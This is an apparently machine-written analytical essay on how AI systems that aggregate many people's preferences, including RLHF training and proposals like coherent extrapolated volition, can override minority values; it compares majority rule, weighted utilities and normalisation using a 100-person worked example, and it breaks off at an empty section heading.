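# Protecting minority values when AI allocates by collective choice

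## How a collective decision can override minority values

When one AI system makes decisions for many people, someone has to decide how to combine their differing wishes into a single course of action. People disagree about religion, sex, food, the treatment of animals and what to do with the wealth of the future, and no system can satisfy all of them. If the system follows the larger group, a smaller one may have its way of life forbidden or its purposes left unfunded, even though the procedure counted each of its members the same as everyone else. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes social choice theory as the study of how differing individual preferences combine into collective decisions. The field goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in the 1780s.

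An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective decision. Examples include taking a majority vote, adding up everybody's gains and losses and picking the option with the highest total, and drawing one name from a hat and doing whatever that person wants. These rules can produce different outcomes from the same preferences, and sometimes a rule produces no outcome at all. In Condorcet's example, one voter ranks three options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses to another and majority voting produces no winner.

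In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues, partly from this case, that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to find. Designers must choose whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum adds that they cannot leave those choices to the AI, because its answer would depend on how they set it up. He compares this to women's suffrage, which women first gained when men voted for it.

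Companies that train chatbots already use an aggregation rule, mostly without thinking of it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, annotators compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the answers that win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the formula at the centre of RLHF as a "hidden ballot box". The comparisons usually go into one anonymous pool, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the resulting models can give minority groups too little weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that if the annotators are an unrepresentative set of contractors, training applies an implicit rule to the contractors' preferences rather than the public's.

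The distortion can also favour a small, vocal group. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a few persistent users taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better there. For now, though, minorities are perhaps more likely to be left out of a decision than to be outvoted, because many choices are never made collectively. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers still settle most of the consequential questions in AI development.

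The stakes are higher when a system allocates things that people need. Wojtowicz and colleagues test several rules for aggregating real people's preferences about who should receive a kidney and how a charity should distribute food. The stakes are highest for an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), proposed that such an AI do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. "Extrapolated" means that the AI acts on a prediction of people's better-informed wishes. For example, a man who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the predicted wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the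 example that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but people have no shared view on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and take no action on the second.

That works for pizza because a topping chosen at one table rarely troubles the next. Much of what minorities care about is different.

### The older worry about majorities

James Madison warned in *The Federalist 10* (1787) against "factions", groups of citizens united by a passion or interest that runs against the rights of others. Voting defeats a faction smaller than half the population, but a larger one wins and then acts as judge in its own cause. Half a century later, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that a wronged person seeking redress in the United States would find the same majority behind public opinion, the legislature, the executive, the army and the juries. He thought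 the majority's hold on opinion was even stronger than its hold on law, because it silenced dissenters without imprisoning them. The encyclopedia entry *Tyranny of the Majority* recounts that John Stuart Mill shared the concern and in 1861 proposed electoral reforms, including proportional representation, to address its political side.

Madison's own remedy was a large republic, with so many parties and interests that a majority with one common motive rarely forms, and if it does, its scattered members have trouble discovering their strength and acting together. The first half of this remedy fails against a *solid majority*, a group of more than half the population whose members agree about everything being decided. Where majorities shift, a farmer who loses on tariffs may win on roads, and whoever outvotes him today has some reason to stay on good terms with him. Under a solid majority,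 the same people win every time. The second half of the remedy seems weak for AI in particular. A system that gathers everyone's preferences and acts on them does the coordinating itself, so a majority spread over the whole world would not need to organise, or even to know that it was one.

### What a minority can lose

A collective decision can take away a minority's own practice, such as a custom, a diet, a form of worship or a sexual life, even if the practice does not affect outsiders. This can happen when most outsiders hold a *nosy preference*, a preference about how other people live, held even where their conduct does not affect the holder. For example, a majority that finds pork revolting may want nobody in the country to eat it, even in private. Nosy preferences are common and often sincere, and a rule that adds up what people want will count them like any others. Protecting the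 practice is easy in theory, because the majority only has to leave the minority alone and loses only the satisfaction of knowing that nobody does the thing it dislikes. Some writers would go further and give each group a world of its own.

Leaving a group alone does not help it if it needs resources for its purposes. A majority can prevent a temple, an archive or a nature reserve without forbidding it, by always spending the money on something else. Madison had this case in mind when he wrote that every shilling of tax the larger party loads onto the smaller is "a shilling saved to their own pockets". The conflict is direct because the majority goes without whatever the minority gets. But a budget can be split, with a quarter going to one purpose and three quarters to another, whereas a ban on a religious rite is hard to split.

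A minority's loss is hardest to deal with when its values concern how others are treated. People who believe that animals should not suffer gain very little from being free to avoid meat themselves, because they object to what happens on other people's farms. A collective decision can give their view effect only by restricting the majority, whether by closing the farms, changing them, or requiring meat to be made some other way. Baum argues that robots that manage livestock and learn their values only from humans could continue the violence of factory farming, and could make it worse where the callousness of farm management replaces the empathy of a human farmhand.

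The Arbital entry is fairly optimistic about this case. Most people would probably not get much out of hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. The group would have to use some of its influence to do so, leaving less for its other aims, and the entry defends this as fair to people who don't share its view. It is debatable whether anyone should have to give up influence to stop cruelty. More importantly, the optimism depends on a guess about what the majority wants, and the entry describes how that guess could be wrong. After full reflection, 90 per cent of humanity might favour a world in which they may create artificial people and hurt them. If they enjoyed ruling over these beings so much that their gains outweighed even a passionate objection from the other 10 per cent, counting how strongly people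 feel would not help the minority.

The minority's view about animals and the majority's dislike of pork are both preferences about how other people live, and in both cases the conduct need not affect the person who objects. Farming harms the pig, while eating pork in private harms no one who objects to it. But people who want to suppress a custom usually claim a victim too, such as the children, the social order or the offender's soul. An aggregation rule that uses only people's preferences cannot distinguish a real victim from an imagined one, so somebody has to decide whose suffering matters, which is a question of *standing*. A filter that discards every preference about other people's conduct would protect the minority that wants to be left alone, but it would also exclude the preferences of the minority that wants to protect animals.

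### Strength of preference and the fallback

A vote records which option a person ranks first, but not their *strength of preference*, or how much the outcome matters to them. A minority may care enormously about something the majority would barely notice. Yudkowsky's original proposal for CEV took strength of preference into account. A minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might yield to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. This could help minorities, but in a dispute over a custom, either side could claim to be the one trying to prevent something.

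Measuring strength is difficult, and the model of choice commonly assumed in RLHF research, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also use, gives an idea of how much can go missing. It assumes that a person picks the option he prefers with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the gap in value to him between the two options. With a gap of 1, he picks his favourite about 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 10, he picks it more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A tenfold difference in how much something matters therefore shows up as the difference between 73 choices in a hundred and practically all of them. A ballot that asks each person once would lose most of even that.

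There is also no agreed unit for comparing how strongly different people hold their values. Baum points to "protected" or "sacred" values, which people refuse to trade against anything. If one person believes that nobody may ever pollute beyond a certain level, and another believes that nobody may ever restrict how he drives, both values would be infinitely strong if measured literally. Designers could cap the measured strength, but that would misrepresent what those people believe.

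Groups may also negotiate instead of voting or adding up preferences. Each party then judges offers against the *disagreement point*, the outcome if negotiation fails, so the result depends on what that outcome is. Two heirs to a house will bargain differently if the alternative to a deal is a forced sale than if the elder can stay on rent-free. An AI that negotiated on behalf of a whole population would also need a disagreement point, and Yudkowsky conceded in a 2023 note on Arbital that one candidate would let a tiny, spiteful group extort everyone else.

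### An example with 100 people

Aggregation rules can be compared by applying each one to the same invented society. It has 100 people, 75 in one group and 25 in another, and it faces two decisions.

One decision is whether the society should ban a custom of the 25. Each of the 75 loses 1 point if anybody practises it, even out of sight on the other side of the world. Each of the 25 loses 10 points if the society bans it.

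The other decision is about 100 units of distant resources, so far away in space or time that none of the 100 people will experience the results. The society can spend each unit on purpose A, which the 75 favour, or on purpose B, which the 25 favour. For example, A might be filling remote solar systems with cities, and B might be keeping them wild. Each person gains 1 point for every unit spent on the purpose they favour.

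| What happens | Each of the 75 | Each of the 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The custom continues | loses 1 | no change |
| The society bans the custom | no change | loses 10 |
| One distant unit goes to purpose A | gains 1 | no change |
| One distant unit goes to purpose B | no change | gains 1 |

The numbers rest on several assumptions. A point is worth the same to everyone, although such comparisons are hard to make between real people. The 75 agree with each other on both decisions, so they form a solid majority, and their objection to the custom is a nosy preference. Each person's preferences for distant resources are linear, meaning that the hundredth unit is worth as much to them as the first. The decision counts all 100 people and no one else.

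The example covers the loss of a practice and the loss of resources. To cover a moral view about others, the first decision can be reversed so that the 75 keep animals in cruel conditions and the 25 object. The table also doesn't specify the disagreement point, which is what happens if the two groups negotiate and fail to agree. The custom might continue while the distant resources go unused, or the 75 might get their way on both decisions. The 25 would have very different reasons to accept an offer in these two cases.

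## The case for majority rule

Majority rule goes badly for the 25 in the example above, but its defenders make a principled case for it that starts from what it means to treat voters as equals.

### Equal votes

If a procedure gives one person's opinion more weight than another's, the second person can reasonably ask why. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, the legal philosopher Waldron calls participation in making the laws "the right of rights". He argues that calling someone a bearer of rights already expresses some confidence in her as a moral thinker who can weigh her own interests against other people's. A society that trusts her that far would need a good reason to deny her an equal say in deciding what rights people have.

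Equal respect doesn't lead to majority rule by itself, though, since drawing one name from a hat also gives everyone the same chance. What singles out majority voting between two options is a theorem. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets three conditions, which Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, restate in simple terms:

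- *Anonymity*: the result does not depend on who holds which preference, only on how many people hold it.
- *Neutrality*: the result does not depend on the names of the options, so the rule cannot favour one of them in advance.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is winning or tied and one person switches to it from the other option, it wins outright.

The 100 people's dispute over the custom can illustrate the proof. Suppose 50 of them vote to ban it, 50 vote to allow it, and the rule's result is a ban. If everyone switches sides, there are still 50 votes each way, so by anonymity the result must still be a ban. But the two options have traded places, so by neutrality the result must now be to allow the custom. No rule can do both, so a 50–50 vote has to be a tie. If one person then switches from "allow" to "ban", positive responsiveness means the ban must win, so 51 votes always beat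 49, and the ban keeps winning as more people switch.

Any rule that protects the 25 has to break one of the theorem's conditions. Giving them extra votes breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds vote for a ban breaks neutrality, because the custom then starts with an advantage. Declaring a tie unless one side leads by a wide margin favours nobody in advance, but it breaks positive responsiveness, because one person changing their vote may no longer settle a tie. Any of these rules might be justified, but someone has to decide which group gets the extra votes, which practices get the higher threshold or how wide the margin should be, and people who lose under the special rule can ask why that person's judgment counted for more than theirs.

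May's theorem cannot show that majority rule is better than a rule that also takes account of strength of preference, because its conditions deal only with which option each person prefers. The theorem also leaves out rules that use chance, such as drawing a name from a hat. Baum's point about designers still applies to majority rule, since somebody has to decide who votes and which two options go on the ballot.

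With more than two options, majority preferences can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example. Horan and colleagues found that May's result extends to cases where one option beats each of the others head to head and nobody is indifferent between any two. In these cases, choosing that option is the only rule that satisfies versions of May's conditions and the further condition that removing a losing option should not change the winner. No rule satisfies all these conditions across a much wider range of cases. When a solid majority has a clear favourite, that favourite always beats every other option head to head. The mathematical case for majority rule is therefore clearest in societies with such a majority, which are also where a minority has most to fear from it.

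### Who decides what the rights are

Waldron objects to the obvious proposal of giving everyone certain rights and letting the majority decide the rest, because people disagree about rights as sincerely as about anything else. In the dispute over abortion, each side believes the other's position is tyrannical, either to women or to unborn children. A bill of rights written in general terms doesn't settle such a dispute, so someone still has to decide it.

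He imagines a citizen on the losing side of a decision who asks why those particular people got to decide, and why they didn't give more weight to the views of those who agreed with her. He thinks the answers are fairly good if an elected legislature decided, because she had the same say as everyone else in choosing its members, and each member's vote counted the same. The answers are much worse, in his view, if a supreme court decided, since she never voted for the judges. Judges who disagree also take a vote. On a court of nine, five can outvote four, so moving the question from the legislature to the court replaces a large majority with a very small one.

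Madison complained that a majority faction acts as judge in its own cause. Waldron replies that this is true of any final authority, because appeals can't go on forever and whoever has the last word rules on whether their own view is acceptable. This is a good answer if the complaint is only about who has the last word, but it is less convincing if the majority gains from the decision. That was Madison's worry about taxes, since a landowner voting on his own tax bill has more at stake than a judge ruling on a stranger's religious rite.

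Waldron accepts part of this. He separates the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about, and says we should worry about tyranny of the majority when they are the same people. Often they aren't, as with abortion, where men and women vote on both sides. Studies of real referendums give some evidence of how often the two groups coincide. But he is also defending majority decisions in a society where most people care about minority rights and disagree about them in good faith. The 100 people don't clearly meet that description. The 25 who lose the vote on the custom are the same 25 who practise it, and the 75 object to it even when it makes no difference to their lives.

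Fallon (2008), in *The Core Of An Uneasy Case For Judicial Review*, argues that the best defence of judicial review rests on which mistakes are worse, not on courts being more likely than legislatures to define vague rights correctly. He compares it with criminal trials, where we favour the defendant because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If violating a right is likewise worse than protecting one too generously, it may make sense to let either a court or the legislature block a law. This extra limit on the majority works well for a minority that wants to be left alone, but it does little for people who want to close cruel farms. The harm they want to stop continues when a law fails to pass, and another veto makes that more likely.

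### Democracy in the far future

Waldron was writing about legislatures and courts. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by a philosopher and a law professor, argues that democracy and markets will still be the best way to run things in a future of advanced AI and space colonies. Goldstein and Salib defend more than majority voting. They count structural arrangements such as the separation of powers as democratic institutions, along with elections, and they treat rights to property, contract, speech and the vote as defining how the whole system works.

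Goldstein and Salib expect one old argument for democracy to matter less as technology makes individual predictions very accurate. This is Condorcet's argument that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two options and they judge independently, a majority of three picks it about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. The argument was never much help to the 25, because their dispute with the 75 isn't about facts.

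Goldstein and Salib put more weight on correcting errors. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies, and the losers accept the result because they expect other chances to win. Voters can do this without knowing in advance which policy is best, as long as they notice that things are going badly and vote out whoever is in charge. Goldstein and Salib think correcting errors will be more valuable in the far future, since the range of possible futures is wider and a mistake could last longer, for example under a dictator who lives for centuries.

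A permanent minority can't correct an error unless enough of the majority also sees it as one. If the 75 are content, too few people will ever see the ban on the custom as a mistake. People who lose every time also lack the expectation of winning later, which keeps losers loyal. Error correction does protect the 25 if the 75 are wrong about what they themselves want, because a majority that comes to regret the ban can reverse it through an election. Decisions about the distant resources would be harder to reverse once someone had turned the solar systems into cities.

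Their other main argument is about *reasonable pluralism*, the fact that sensible people hold different moral values. Voting lets different groups influence decisions, legislatures let them work out explicit compromises, and rights stop larger groups from overriding smaller ones. Goldstein and Salib expect these ways of living together without agreeing to matter more when the population includes enhanced humans, digital copies of human minds and many kinds of AI, whose goals may differ far more than people's do today.

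They also draw on a theory of why democratic leaders provide public goods. A dictator can stay in power by paying off a few generals, but a leader who needs the support of half the population can't afford to pay everyone individually. It is cheaper to build roads and fund science, which the minority can use too. The minority does benefit, but only from goods that everybody values. Wild solar systems are worth nothing to the 75 in the example, so a leader who needs their votes has no reason to provide any.

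How much this kind of democracy would protect the 25 depends mostly on its limits on the majority. Goldstein and Salib prefer to divide space resources through property rights and trade, so they would not put the 100 distant units to a vote. To stop people from winning elections by mass-producing AI voters, they suggest rules that an ordinary majority could not repeal. These proposals are sensible, but they again raise Waldron's question of who gets to write the limits.

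*What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* (Masley, 2026) distinguishes two ideas of democracy that help to explain the disagreement. *Pluralist democracy* gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed, including ways to block decisions, without letting any of them force their vision of the good life on everyone else. *Homogenizing democracy* tries to find the true values, which it assumes most people already hold openly or in secret, and organise all of society around them. Someone who holds the second idea can treat a minority's objections as illegitimate because the objectors are supposedly out of touch with what good people want.

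Masley's example is a small town that votes on everything anyone builds there. The town is about 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, and the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If most of the Catholics think the mosque would teach a false religion that sends people to hell, it probably won't get built. Religious uniformity would then follow, without anyone proposing it, from the fair-sounding rule that a town should control how people use its resources.

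Masley would apply the same distinction to AI products. If a quarter of the public likes a product and half hates it, he does not think the half who hate it should be able to abolish it for that reason. He also opposes making chatbots match the average person's opinions, and would prefer different communities to have powerful models of their own. But that assumes there are many models and nobody has to use any particular one. He accepts that the question would change if a single AI came to decide basically everything that happens on Earth.

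### A 51 per cent majority and a powerful AI

Cederborg's argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* starts from the *Condorcet criterion*, which requires a voting rule to choose the option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, if there is one. Many people would accept this requirement. Cederborg then defines a "Condorcet AI" as a powerful AI that bases its decisions on what billions of people would want after extrapolation and picks outcomes in a way that meets the criterion.

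Suppose that 51 per cent of these people vote as a bloc and have a mild preference, all else equal, for the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Their favourite outcome, which includes this harm, wins a majority vote against every alternative, including leaving the 49 per cent alone or hurting them only slightly. An AI that meets the criterion therefore has to choose it. This holds even if the 49 per cent regard it as the worst thing that could possibly happen, because the strength of their objection doesn't change how anyone votes.

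Allowing the AI to use chance doesn't help the minority if it chooses between lotteries by the same method. Scott Garrabrant proposed a version of the criterion in which the options are lotteries over outcomes, so that one option might give the minority's favourite a 49 per cent chance. But the majority prefers a lottery that is certain to produce its own favourite, so that lottery beats all the others.

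This is an extreme example, and real majorities this large would not agree about everything. Cederborg thinks it is common for people to want others to suffer for its own sake, and mentions the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture, but he doesn't estimate how common this is. He also suggests that extrapolation could make solid majorities more likely if many people want to share the majority's values.

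The argument is worrying even under weaker assumptions than these. If an AI decides issues one at a time, a majority only has to agree on each issue, and the issue could be a ban on a rite rather than torture. Even a weak preference among 51 per cent is then enough to pass the ban.

I think Waldron could accept most of this. He grants that people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on who goes overboard, but thinks they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave. Cederborg's majority is voting on who goes overboard. But the difference between the two kinds of vote is small, because a general rule against a custom still singles out a group if only its members practise it.

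### What restrains majorities now

Ordinary democracies also decide by majority vote, and most narrow majorities don't torment the other half of the population. This is surely partly because most people don't want to. But a majority that did want to would also face practical obstacles, and the case for majority rule has always relied on those obstacles more than its defenders tend to say.

The most basic obstacle to persecution is that people fight back. Cederborg points out that a narrow majority that barely cares about persecuting a minority will not vote for a policy that leads to civil war. In the 100-person example, each of the 75 gains only 1 point from banning the custom. If each of them would lose 50 points in a revolt, the ban stops being worthwhile once the chance of a revolt goes above just 2 per cent.

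A powerful AI that did whatever the vote required could push the chance of revolt close to zero by detecting resistance early and making it hopeless. Goldstein and Salib doubt that revolt will become impossible, because new technology could give ordinary citizens more dangerous weapons, and AI agents with goals of their own might clash with the leaders they are supposed to serve. Both are possible, but neither makes revolt more feasible when one obedient AI is much stronger than everyone else.

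Masley thinks democracy depends on most people adding a lot of economic value and being able to stop cooperating if someone threatens their political power. AI could erode this leverage, and he worries that democracy may turn out to have been a lucky phase. Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that a government that taxed AI production would still depend on the citizens who owned the AIs. They add that even if one company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it or regulate it heavily. This is a fair reply to the worry that a rich elite will ignore the public, but it doesn't reassure an unpopular minority, because voters who can take a company's property can also take the minority's.

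Shifting coalitions also protect minorities. Suppose the 75 all dislike the custom but disagree about the distant resources, with 38 favouring purpose A and 37 favouring another purpose, C. The 25 can offer the 38 their votes on the resources in return for keeping the custom, which gives the two groups 63 votes together. Each of the 38 loses 1 point on the custom and gains 100 on the resources. But this works only because people can trade votes across issues. If an AI already knows everyone's preferences and counts them one issue at a time, they can't trade votes, and the custom loses 75 to 25.

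Finally, a group that isn't sure of winning has a reason to bargain before the vote. Polls can be wrong, supporters may stay at home and the next election may go the other way. An AI that reads preferences directly removes most of this doubt. Cederborg notes that designers could restore it by having each person's delegate negotiate as if chance would settle the vote. The majority in his example would then drop its plan immediately, and even small minorities could win some concessions. But this approach would also invite the extortion that Yudkowsky conceded.

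The practical restraints mostly fail against a single powerful AI that does what the majority wants, unless its designers build in replacements. Goldstein and Salib's best answer is that democracies should never let such an AI come to power. They observe that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, divided government and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance. They also don't see why groups with different values would agree to create such an AI. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but it is limited evidence here because no earlier institution had an obedient AI to enforce its decisions.

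### The example by vote

If the 100 people vote on the custom, the ban wins by 75 votes to 25. Under the ban, the 25 lose a total of 250 points, while the 75 avoid losing a total of 75.

The society has more than two options for the distant resources, because it could give purpose A any whole number of units from 0 to 100. But all 75 people who favour A prefer more units for it to fewer, so giving A all 100 units beats each of the other 100 possible divisions by 75 to 25. The Condorcet criterion therefore requires that division, which leaves purpose B with nothing although a quarter of the population favours it.

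Voting on both decisions as a package makes no difference. A ban and all 100 units for A is the best outcome for each of the 75, so it beats every other package. Each of the 75 ends up with 100 points and each of the 25 with minus 10. The 25 have nothing to offer in a deal, because the 75 already have everything they want. In the version where the 75 keep animals in cruel conditions and the 25 object, the vote to let the cruelty continue passes by the same margin.

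The vote would still ban the custom and give all 100 distant units to A if the majority had only 51 people and the minority had 49. The minority would then lose 490 points from the ban, while the majority would be spared a loss of 51.

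## The case for weighted and proportional influence

The vote on the custom gives a person who would lose 10 points the same weight as a person who would lose 1. The most direct correction is to add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the highest total. A ban would cause losses of 250 points and prevent losses of only 75, so the custom continues.

This depends on the size of the minority as well as on its feelings. If only 5 of the 100 people practised the custom, a ban would cost them 50 points, while the custom would cost the other 95 people 95 points, and the society would ban it. To find the general threshold, let a be the minority's share of the population. Each of its members loses s points from a ban, and everyone else loses 1 point without one. The ban then costs a × s per head of population and the custom costs 1 − a, so the minority wins only if

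s > (1 − a) / a.

To win, a minority of 25 per cent has to care more than 3 times as strongly as everyone else, a minority of 5 per cent more than 19 times and a minority of 1 per cent more than 99 times. With the example's ratio of 10, a group of ten people keeps its custom by 100 points to 90, and a group of nine loses it by 91 to 90. If an AI added up preferences across the whole world, a people of one million among eight billion would have to care about 8,000 times as strongly as the others, if all the others opposed its custom. Most of them would never have heard of the custom, so they would be indifferent and add nothing to either side. But an AI that predicted what they would want if they knew more might find that they do oppose it.

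Adding up the strengths of people's preferences does not help the 25 people in the minority on the distant resources. Each unit spent on purpose A adds 75 points to the total and each unit spent on B adds 25, however many units each purpose already has, so all 100 units go to A. This result depends on assuming that preferences are linear. If each person's gain grew with the logarithm of the units spent on their purpose, the total would be highest with 75 units for A and 25 for B.

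Choosing the option with the smallest total loss can help people whose values concern how others are treated. Suppose 25 people each lose 10 points while the other 75 keep animals in cruel conditions, and the 75 would each lose 1 point by stopping. The rule favours stopping, because 75 points lost is less than 250. A right to be left alone could not produce that result. But the same arithmetic would let 25 people who passionately dislike pork take it away from 75 who mildly enjoy it.

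Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives some support to adding up individual utilities. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise it, if society's preferences follow the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem leaves the weights open, so designers could protect a small minority by raising its members' weights. With 5 practitioners, a weight of just over 1.9 on each would save the custom.

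Designers don't have to name the favoured group in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor is the same as maximising a weighted total, with extra weight on whoever would otherwise fall below it. They tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. The floor held for everyone, but average welfare fell as they raised it, mostly because meeting the wishes of a few people lowered welfare for the rest.

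### Comparing one person's strength with another's

The example skips the hardest step, which is comparing one person's points with another's. If we multiply all of one person's utilities by a million, she still makes the same choices, so we can't infer from her choices alone how her points compare with her neighbour's. A common answer is to *normalise*, which means rescaling everyone's utilities to the same size before adding them.

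One version sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. In the example, the best and worst outcomes are 101 points apart for each of the 75 and 110 points apart for each of the 25. After rescaling, support for the ban totals 75 × 1/101, or about 0.74, and opposition totals 25 × 10/110, or about 2.27, so the custom survives. If the 75 stopped caring about the distant resources, the custom would be the only thing that mattered to them. Each would then count as a full unit of support for the ban, and it would pass by 75 to 2.27, even though the 75 disliked the custom no more than before.

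Cederborg gives an extreme example of this in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, using a version that gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. His character Bob gives the highest possible utility to one outcome and the lowest to all the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, with N possible outcomes, the standard deviation of Bob's utilities (the square root of the variance) is about 1/√N. Rescaling it to 1 therefore puts his favourite about √N above everything else. For an ordinary person whose utilities are spread evenly, the gap between best and worst is only about 3.5.

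The outcomes here include every AI design that could replace the present one, so N is extremely large. If there were a trillion trillion outcomes, √N would be a trillion, and Bob could outvote more than 280 billion people who all thought his choice was the worst possible. Cederborg argues that Bob gets his way whatever he wants.

Bob is a very strange person and may not exist, but if people could choose what to report, anyone could gain control by claiming to be like him. The version that runs from 0 to 1 limits Bob to one unit of influence, which seems clearly better, although it still rewards having few concerns. And if the society takes people's word for how many points they would lose, each of the 75 can claim to lose 10, and the ban wins by 750 to 250.

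### Averaging moral views

Another way to stop people from exaggerating is to scale everyone's moral outlook to the same size and then average them. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2018 for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. They described each participant by a list of the weights that person gave to each feature of a case, such as a victim's age. The car would follow the average of all the lists.

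*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) tests the idea on a simple model with a majority and a minority, in which everyone within a group has the same list. It represents the two lists as arrows of equal length and measures the groups' disagreement by the angle between them. At 90 degrees the groups disagree on half of all cases, and at 180 degrees on all of them.

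Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases. In this geometry, a 25 per cent minority wins about 23 per cent of these cases when the arrows are 60 degrees apart, 20 per cent at 90 degrees, 9 per cent at 150 and none at 180. The car follows only the direction of the average, and when two arrows point nearly opposite ways, the smaller group's arrow mostly shortens the average without turning it much.

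Strategic reporting makes things worse for the minority, because the majority can always cancel the minority's pull by reporting views further from the minority's than its real ones. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable position, where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. For a 25 per cent minority, such a position exists if the arrows are less than about 160 degrees apart. At wider angles, one group can always gain by changing its report. Taking the median of each number removes an individual's incentive to lie, but it doesn't help the minority, because in this model the median is always the majority's view.

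Feffer and colleagues treated groups as uniform only to keep the analysis simple, and real groups are more varied. But the result is a useful warning that a method can use everyone's answers and still leave a minority with much less than its share.

### Human feedback as a voting rule

RLHF, the standard method of training on human feedback, pools people's comparisons of answers and fits one score to each possible answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, these scores rank answers by the *Borda rule*, a voting method that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. This happens because the fitting process adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number.

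The Borda rule can protect minorities better than a majority vote. Suppose a chatbot could give five answers to a question about the custom. The 75 rank a condemnation first, then a neutral description, then three clumsy answers. The 25 rank the neutral description first, then the clumsy answers, and the condemnation last. The condemnation gets 75 × 4 = 300 points and the neutral description gets 75 × 3 + 25 × 4 = 325, so the neutral description wins even though three quarters of the people prefer the condemnation.

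But if we remove two of the clumsy answers, the condemnation wins by 150 to 125. The minority's protection depended on how many clumsy answers happened to be on the list. Near-duplicate answers can change the scores in a similar way, and according to the survey, language models produce many rewordings of one answer. Many developers also replace annotators' split votes with the majority verdict before training. This turns the method into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, and the condemnation always comes first under that rule.

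Pooling comparisons also hides how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose the 100 people compare a ban with no ban, choosing according to the formula that RLHF usually assumes. The 75 who favour the ban pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and the 25 who oppose it almost never do, so the ban wins about 55 per cent of the pooled comparisons. A population in which all 100 people preferred the ban by about 0.19 points would produce the same figure. A ban would add 19 points of total welfare in that population but remove 175 in the first.

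The survey shows that this problem arises whenever the relationship between strength of preference and choice is nonlinear. It also reports a remedy that needs fairly little data. Under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary, two comparisons from each annotator, linked to the same person, are enough to work out what kinds of voter the population contains. How long people take to choose may also partly indicate how much they care.

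The next stage of training can magnify a small lead. Developers adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers more often, and a setting controls how strongly it favours them. If the model starts out equally likely to support or oppose the ban, the 55 per cent lead gives 55 per cent support at a setting of 1. At a setting of 10 it gives 87 per cent, and at 50 the opposing answer practically disappears.

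This helps reconcile two descriptions of RLHF that seem to conflict. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model fitted to pooled comparisons, without further sharpening, has the same effect on people's welfare as drawing an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. This method is proportional if the annotators resemble the population, but sharpening the model afterwards brings it closer to winner-takes-all.

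Newer work tries to keep the groups apart during training. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) separated the different patterns of preference while the model learned its scores. Overall accuracy in matching preferences rose from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The experiment used a controlled setting without noise, so it shows that averaging alone can cause the unfairness but gives little idea of how much this matters in commercial chatbots.

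Whether influence should be proportional depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from annotators who have some authority over what the system does. A wide range of people matters more than exact proportions for finding out which answers cause harm, since one person from a tiny community may spot something a thousand others miss. Proportions directly affect fairness when the annotators represent the public, as when a developer consults a sample of citizens.

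### Answers in proportion to the population

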